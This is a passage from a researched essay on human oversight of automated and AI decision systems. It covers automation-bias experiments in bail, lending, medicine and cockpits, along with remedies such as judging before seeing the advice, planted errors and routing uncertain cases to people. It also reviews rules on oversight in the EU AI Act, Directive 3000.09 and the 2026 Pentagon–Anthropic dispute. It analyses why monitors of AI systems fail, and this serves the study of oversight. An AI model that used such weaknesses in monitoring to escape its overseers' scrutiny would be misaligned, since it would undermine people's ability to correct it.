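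Good average results can hide the cases in which bad advice misleads a doctor. The title of a 2026 paper, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, describes both effects. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both novices and experts.

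### Judging before seeing the advice

The most successful change in Green and Chen's experiment was to ask people for their own prediction before showing them the algorithm's. For each version, they measured how much of the performance gap between unaided people and the algorithm it closed. Showing the algorithm's prediction from the start closed 46% of the gap for bail and 68% for loans. Asking people to predict first raised this to 60% and 82%. It also reduced the racial difference in how far high predictions moved people, by about four-fifths.

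Accuracy improved slightly, from 0.774 to 0.782 for bail. Part of the improvement came from practice. People's first predictions in each case, made before they saw the algorithm's answer, were better than those of people who never saw its answers, apparently because they had learned from its answers in earlier cases.

The medical evidence on order is less clear, since doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues improved whether the AI's opinion came first or second. A doctor using a language model may also type in their own view before asking for advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that this can make the model's advice better or worse. If the model repeats the doctor's mistake, the doctor may take this as independent confirmation. The software and the reviewer should therefore each form an opinion without seeing the other's.

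Judging a case before seeing the algorithm's recommendation also uses up much of the time automation was meant to save. That delay is acceptable in mortgage underwriting, but not for a missile crew with ten seconds to decide.

### Explanations

These experiments give little support to explanations, a popular remedy. Green and Chen showed some participants which facts had raised or lowered the algorithm's prediction, but these participants predicted no better than those who saw only the prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations, or between those with and without a display of the AI's confidence.

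An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained significant errors. It also describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

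The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could see exactly how much gender and nationality had contributed to each grade, which most reviewers can't, but this did not lead them to reject the discriminatory advice.

### Training and planted errors

In a second cockpit experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several simple remedies. Some students worked alone and others in pairs, and half saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Neither the second person nor the reminder reduced errors. The second person also had arithmetic problems to do, but co-pilots and command-post crews have other work too.

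Students who had learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. This training did not help them notice events that the aid had failed to announce, which fits Hawley's doubts about whether training could make Patriot crews good monitors. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that people relied less on faulty automation when they had to account for their performance or accuracy.

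Another idea is to plant known errors among the real cases, so that reviewers always have something to find. If 200 of 10,000 decisions are wrong, a reviewer meets an error about once in 50 cases, and adding 300 planted errors raises that to about once in 20. There is little direct evidence that this works. The students in the cockpit experiment met 12 faults in 100 events, far more than they would with a good system, and still missed many of them. But nobody told them at the time which ones they had missed, whereas reviewers in a planted-error scheme normally find out.

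People in Green and Chen's experiment did worse when they got feedback on the outcome after every case. They matched the algorithm's prediction 43% of the time in the first bail case and about 26% of the time after that, and they began to predict 0% or 100% more often. A single outcome teaches people very little about probabilities, because a borrower with a 30% risk of default may default even if the prediction was right.

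Planted errors avoid this problem because the reviewer's answer is clearly right or wrong. The Joint Research Centre recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, according to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). Green and Chen's result suggests that these data should be totals over many cases.

Even if planted errors don't improve vigilance, they help to measure it. If a reviewer catches 50 of 100 planted errors, the reviewer's true detection rate is probably between 40% and 60%. The organisation also has to include decisions that experts agree are sound and count how many the reviewer reverses. Otherwise it will reward reviewers who reject everything.

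### Sending only uncertain cases to people

A reviewer who sees fewer sound decisions has fewer chances to reverse them wrongly. Suppose the software in the opening example marks 500 of its 10,000 decisions as uncertain, including 120 of the 200 errors, and the same reviewer checks only those 500. The reviewer corrects 60 errors and wrongly reverses 19 (5%) of the 380 sound decisions. The number of errors falls from 200 to 159, instead of rising to 590 as it does when the reviewer checks every decision.

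New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about 2 million injury claims a year, designed software in 2018 that could approve simple claims but not decline any. If information was missing, or the claim was complex and unlikely to qualify, the software passed the case to staff. Because the corporation accepted about 96% of claims, the software could still take over much of the routine work.

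Routing difficult cases to people depends on the software being able to identify when it is likely to be wrong. In the example, no one would see the 80 errors that the software made with high confidence. The Patriot batteries' computers classified friendly aircraft as missiles, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they marked these classifications as doubtful. Routing also depends on people being good at the difficult cases they receive. In the car-loan experiment, human underwriters did worst on the complex, risky loans that a lender would normally send to them.

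Only 3 of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. In those 3, people and AI together did better than either alone by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Giving the reviewer separate information

A reviewer has little to add if the software has the same data and uses it better. The best field evidence comes from bail decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and the evidence suggests they made more use of relevant information it didn't have.

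This matches the trade-credit experiment, in which suppliers' discretion reduced risk only for obscure customers on whom the model had little information. It also explains why an average can be misleading. Banning overrides would make most judges' decisions more accurate but a few judges' decisions less accurate, so a court might do better to identify those few.

Separate evidence is not enough if people don't look at it. The cockpit students had gauges that were always right and followed the aid anyway. One way round this is to collect the opinions separately and combine them by a fixed rule, so nobody has to decide whom to believe, but people then only contribute evidence and no longer supervise the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined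 several people's diagnoses with those of several AI models were more accurate than people or AI alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistake.

### Should software have to be better than people first?

Some researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, conclude that human oversight cannot make up for a mediocre system. They argue that in high-stakes use, a tool should generally take over a decision only if it is significantly better than a competent expert at making it.

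They reason that complacency sets in when a system mostly works, and that neither experience nor training reliably prevents it. The most dangerous system is therefore one that is good enough for people to trust but not good enough to leave alone. Once a system is much better than people, complacency matters much less, because an attentive reviewer would have added little. When no tool can handle the whole decision well enough, they recommend dividing the decision and automating only the parts that software does extremely well. They allow some use of weaker tools that have information people lack, as long as a person still does the full job of deciding.

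The argument fits the evidence on monitoring, but its standard is probably too strict as a general rule. The cockpit aid was far from perfect, yet students who had it made fewer errors in total. A hospital that waited for near-perfect software would give up the improvements that doctors have made with imperfect advice. Software that is better than doctors on average could also be worse for patients with a rare disease, so the comparison has to cover each important kind of case separately.

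A different objection is that accuracy is not the only reason to have a reviewer. Green and Chen list other requirements of a fair procedure, including consistency and a way to correct decisions. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) also examines human oversight as a means to fairness. Someone refused a loan may want to present new facts to a person who can act on them, and to know who is responsible for the decision. The accuracy scores in these experiments do not measure whether a reviewer meets those needs.

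Appeals also raise the share of wrong decisions among the cases a reviewer sees. Suppose 400 of the original 10,000 people contest their decisions, including 100 of the 200 whose cases the software got wrong. The error rate among the contested decisions is 25%. A reviewer who corrects half the errors could now wrongly reverse almost 17% of the sound decisions without increasing the total number of errors. People who appeal may also bring documents that the software didn't have. But appeals help only people who know that a decision was made about them and have time to contest it, so they offer no protection against a mistaken missile launch.

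Adding a reviewer does not easily provide accountability. A reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad may take the blame for a system they couldn't really correct. Green and Chen call this position a "moral crumple zone". The people who designed the system or chose to use it had far more influence over how often it would be wrong.

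## Rules that require a human decision

The best-known rules on human oversight rarely require a person to make each decision. Article 22 of the GDPR comes closest by prohibiting some fully automated decisions, with broad exceptions. The EU's AI Act and the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons mostly require only that people be able to understand a system and intervene.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

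The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and reserved its heaviest duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as the circumstances call for it, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
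- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that brings it to a safe state

A bank could let software refuse thousands of loans a day and still comply, as long as a competent employee monitored it and could reverse its decisions. The main exception is software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other biometric data, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

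Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles cover most of what a supervisor needs, but neither sets a minimum time per case. The requirement that supervisors be aware of automation bias is also modest, since teaching students about it in the cockpit experiments solved only part of the problem.

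Software that assesses people's creditworthiness is high-risk under the Act, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Providers of some other systems can avoid the category by showing that their software doesn't materially influence decisions. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption, so a credit bureau could not use SCHUFA's argument that it only supplies information.

The Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. European Commission guidelines from 2025 suggest that some uses of logistic regression may fall outside it too. An applicant refused a loan by such a model would have to rely on the GDPR, which applies whatever method the lender uses.

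Lenders don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply to credit assessment from 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

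One reason for the delay was to let companies see the technical standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The standards matter particularly for Article 14, which gives no measure of effective oversight, so they may largely determine what it means in practice.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The AI Act does not apply to military systems. In the United States, the main rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

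The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each shot, although many people think it does. Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that even a four-star general had misdescribed the directive, and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in it. The 2023 text doesn't contain the phrase either.

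It also leaves "appropriate" undefined. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. That reason is fair, since a crew facing a salvo of ballistic missiles may be unable to approve every shot, while a crew watching a single aircraft near an airport often can. But leaving the term undefined means that somebody has to decide what is appropriate for each weapon.

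US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 generally requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop.

Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt from this review if it were new. The exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and the like against "materiel" targets, such as missiles, when attacks come very fast or in large numbers. The exemption makes sense because speed matters most in such attacks, but the Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Exempt weapons still need testing and trained operators.

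A weapon that engages targets selected by an operator counts as only semi-autonomous and also avoids the review. Software may find the targets, suggest them to the operator and time the shot. An operator who accepts every suggestion without reading it would still formally have selected the targets. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem by treating an influential score as the decision itself, but the directive has no equivalent rule. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software, from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

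The operator can also select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the original approval allows the drones to find and attack each one separately.

The directive is more precise about controls, requiring them to show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, and to give clear feedback on the system's status. The requirement to distinguish these actions might have prevented the confusion over "ready" launchers in 2003. The feedback requirement had been in force for almost two years when the Gettysburg's crew fired on two US jets without knowing that IFF was failing.

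Outsiders can't easily check how well the senior review works. Pentagon officials would not discuss which weapons had been through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called for limits on these waivers and noted that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones. Congress has since legislated on notification of waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA).

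### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disagreed over who may set limits on military AI. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to let the department use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon rejected these limits on 27 February, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

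Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Arms Control Association describes the department's actions against the company as coercive and unprecedented.

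Judging by these statements, the two sides disagreed more about who could rule out such weapons than about whether to use them now. "Any lawful use" does little to limit autonomy, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons and the department can rewrite it. But a supplier's contract terms are a poor substitute for public rules, since nobody votes on them and the next supplier may not insist on them.

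The government has since made its position official policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that US forces depend on. It also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop could meet that definition, and perhaps so could someone who corrects the system only after a mistaken strike.

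The memorandum also gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. The department appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest available.

Some senators tried to influence the rewrite of the directive. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would balance rapid adoption with preventing adversaries from manipulating weapons into firing on friendly forces. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill meant to keep lethal force under human authority.

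### Negotiations in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013 but have not agreed on a definition. A growing number want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

In its 2023 New Agenda for Peace, the UN called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. A group of government experts has met on the subject since 2016 and was still discussing a draft text in 2025, according to Just Security. Governments disagree about whether any rules should be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have resisted a treaty.

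A binding treaty would achieve little if its wording were vague. "Meaningful human control", a common phrase in these debates, is no clearer than "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under a treaty built on either phrase, one country could require human approval for every shot while another required only that someone switch the weapon on.

### The case against requiring a person

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Yiling Chen, examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the experimental evidence suggests people mostly can't. Green argues that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing out that a person has the final say. If the system causes harm, the agency and its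 supplier can shift the blame to that person.

On this argument, an oversight rule can be worse than no rule. The rule does harm if the agency would otherwise have abandoned the flawed system, because it makes the system acceptable. But if the agency would have used the system anyway, even a weak reviewer may help a few people.

Green wants institutions, rather than individuals, to be the main check on algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, but institutional oversight can also lack power. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted.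 Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, according to the EDPS.

Green and Chen took the term "moral crumple zone" from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly end up protecting the technology, by bearing responsibility for a failure they had little control over. Three Mile Island is one of her examples.

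The Soviet delegation's account of Chernobyl is an even clearer case of operators being blamed. But operators aren't always punished. US commanders disciplined nobody for the Vincennes shootdown and announced no punishments for the Patriot ones. Having a person in the loop can also spread responsibility so widely that nobody is held responsible.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticise lawmakers for adding a person without deciding what the person is for. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see a weakness in the software, notice that people are better at that task, and assume that adding a person will combine the strengths of both. It may instead combine their weaknesses, with people making the software slower and less consistent while its speed leaves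 them no time to think.

They list nine roles that a person might have. Someone might correct errors, keep things running in a breakdown, justify a decision, protect the dignity of the people affected, take responsibility, deliberately slow the process, or help people deal with the system. Some people are there only as a stand-in, or to preserve a job.

A loan officer whose job is to correct errors should review the cases where the software's confidence is low, and ideally judge them before seeing its output. An officer whose job is to give applicants a hearing should see anyone who asks, including people the software was right to refuse. If the law requires only "human oversight", a bank can choose whichever role costs least.

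Crootof and colleagues use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. The final version is clearer about the overseer's abilities, but it gives the purpose of oversight only as reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is too general to define the overseer's job.

### Replies from railways and reactors

None of this shows that lawmakers should remove the person, who may be there to hear appeals rather than spot errors. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the person and the machine as one system, which they say regulators have done successfully for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide.

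US rules for computerised train control address the problem Bainbridge described by making designers partly responsible for keeping the operator attentive. Designers must give the operator active tasks, feedback on what the automation is doing, and advance warning when the operator has to act.

Reactor rules go further. While a US power reactor is running, a licensed operator must be at the controls and a senior operator in the control room. Operators have to pass a written exam and a practical test to get a licence, and a practical test every year to keep it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also require changes to procedures and equipment, as it did after Three Mile Island and Salem.

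These are good replies to the claim that human oversight can't work, but the arrangements are hard to copy. The United States has 94 commercial reactors and a specialist regulator for them, while thousands of companies use lending software to make decisions. Reactors also have an automatic shutdown system that backs up the operators, so safety seldom depends on a person noticing one wrong answer among many right ones. Nuclear regulators learned some of these lessons from accidents, but a regulator of lending software would get fewer such warnings because wrongful refusals cause no visible damage.

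### What counts as proof

The rules also differ in the evidence they demand that oversight works.

| Rule | Testing | Training | Staffing | Records of intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Act | Providers test the system, and those selling credit-scoring software certify it themselves | Overseers need suitable training and competence | No number, except two people to confirm most biometric matches | Systems keep automatic logs, but users don't have to count overrides |
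| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests before use and after changes | The armed services certify that operators have had training | No number | The department collects data after fielding, but the directive doesn't specifically mention overrides |
| US reactor rules | Plants test equipment and procedures | Operators pass exams and yearly practical tests | Minimum numbers for each shift | Owners analyse unplanned shutdowns, including manual ones |

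Only the reactor rules require regular tests of the people who supervise. The Department of Defense does ask for a demonstration, before a newly reviewed weapon enters service, that its controls and training allow appropriate human judgement. This is more than the AI Act requires of a lender, but the Department does not define "appropriate", so it is hard to see what result would count as a failure.

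Override counts alone would not prove much, because a bank whose staff never reverse a refusal may have excellent software or inattentive staff. To find out which, the bank would need to test its staff on cases with known answers. The technical standards for the AI Act could require lenders to run such tests before December 2027. Armed forces could run similar tests in exercises by adding friendly aircraft with failed transponders to the simulated attacks.
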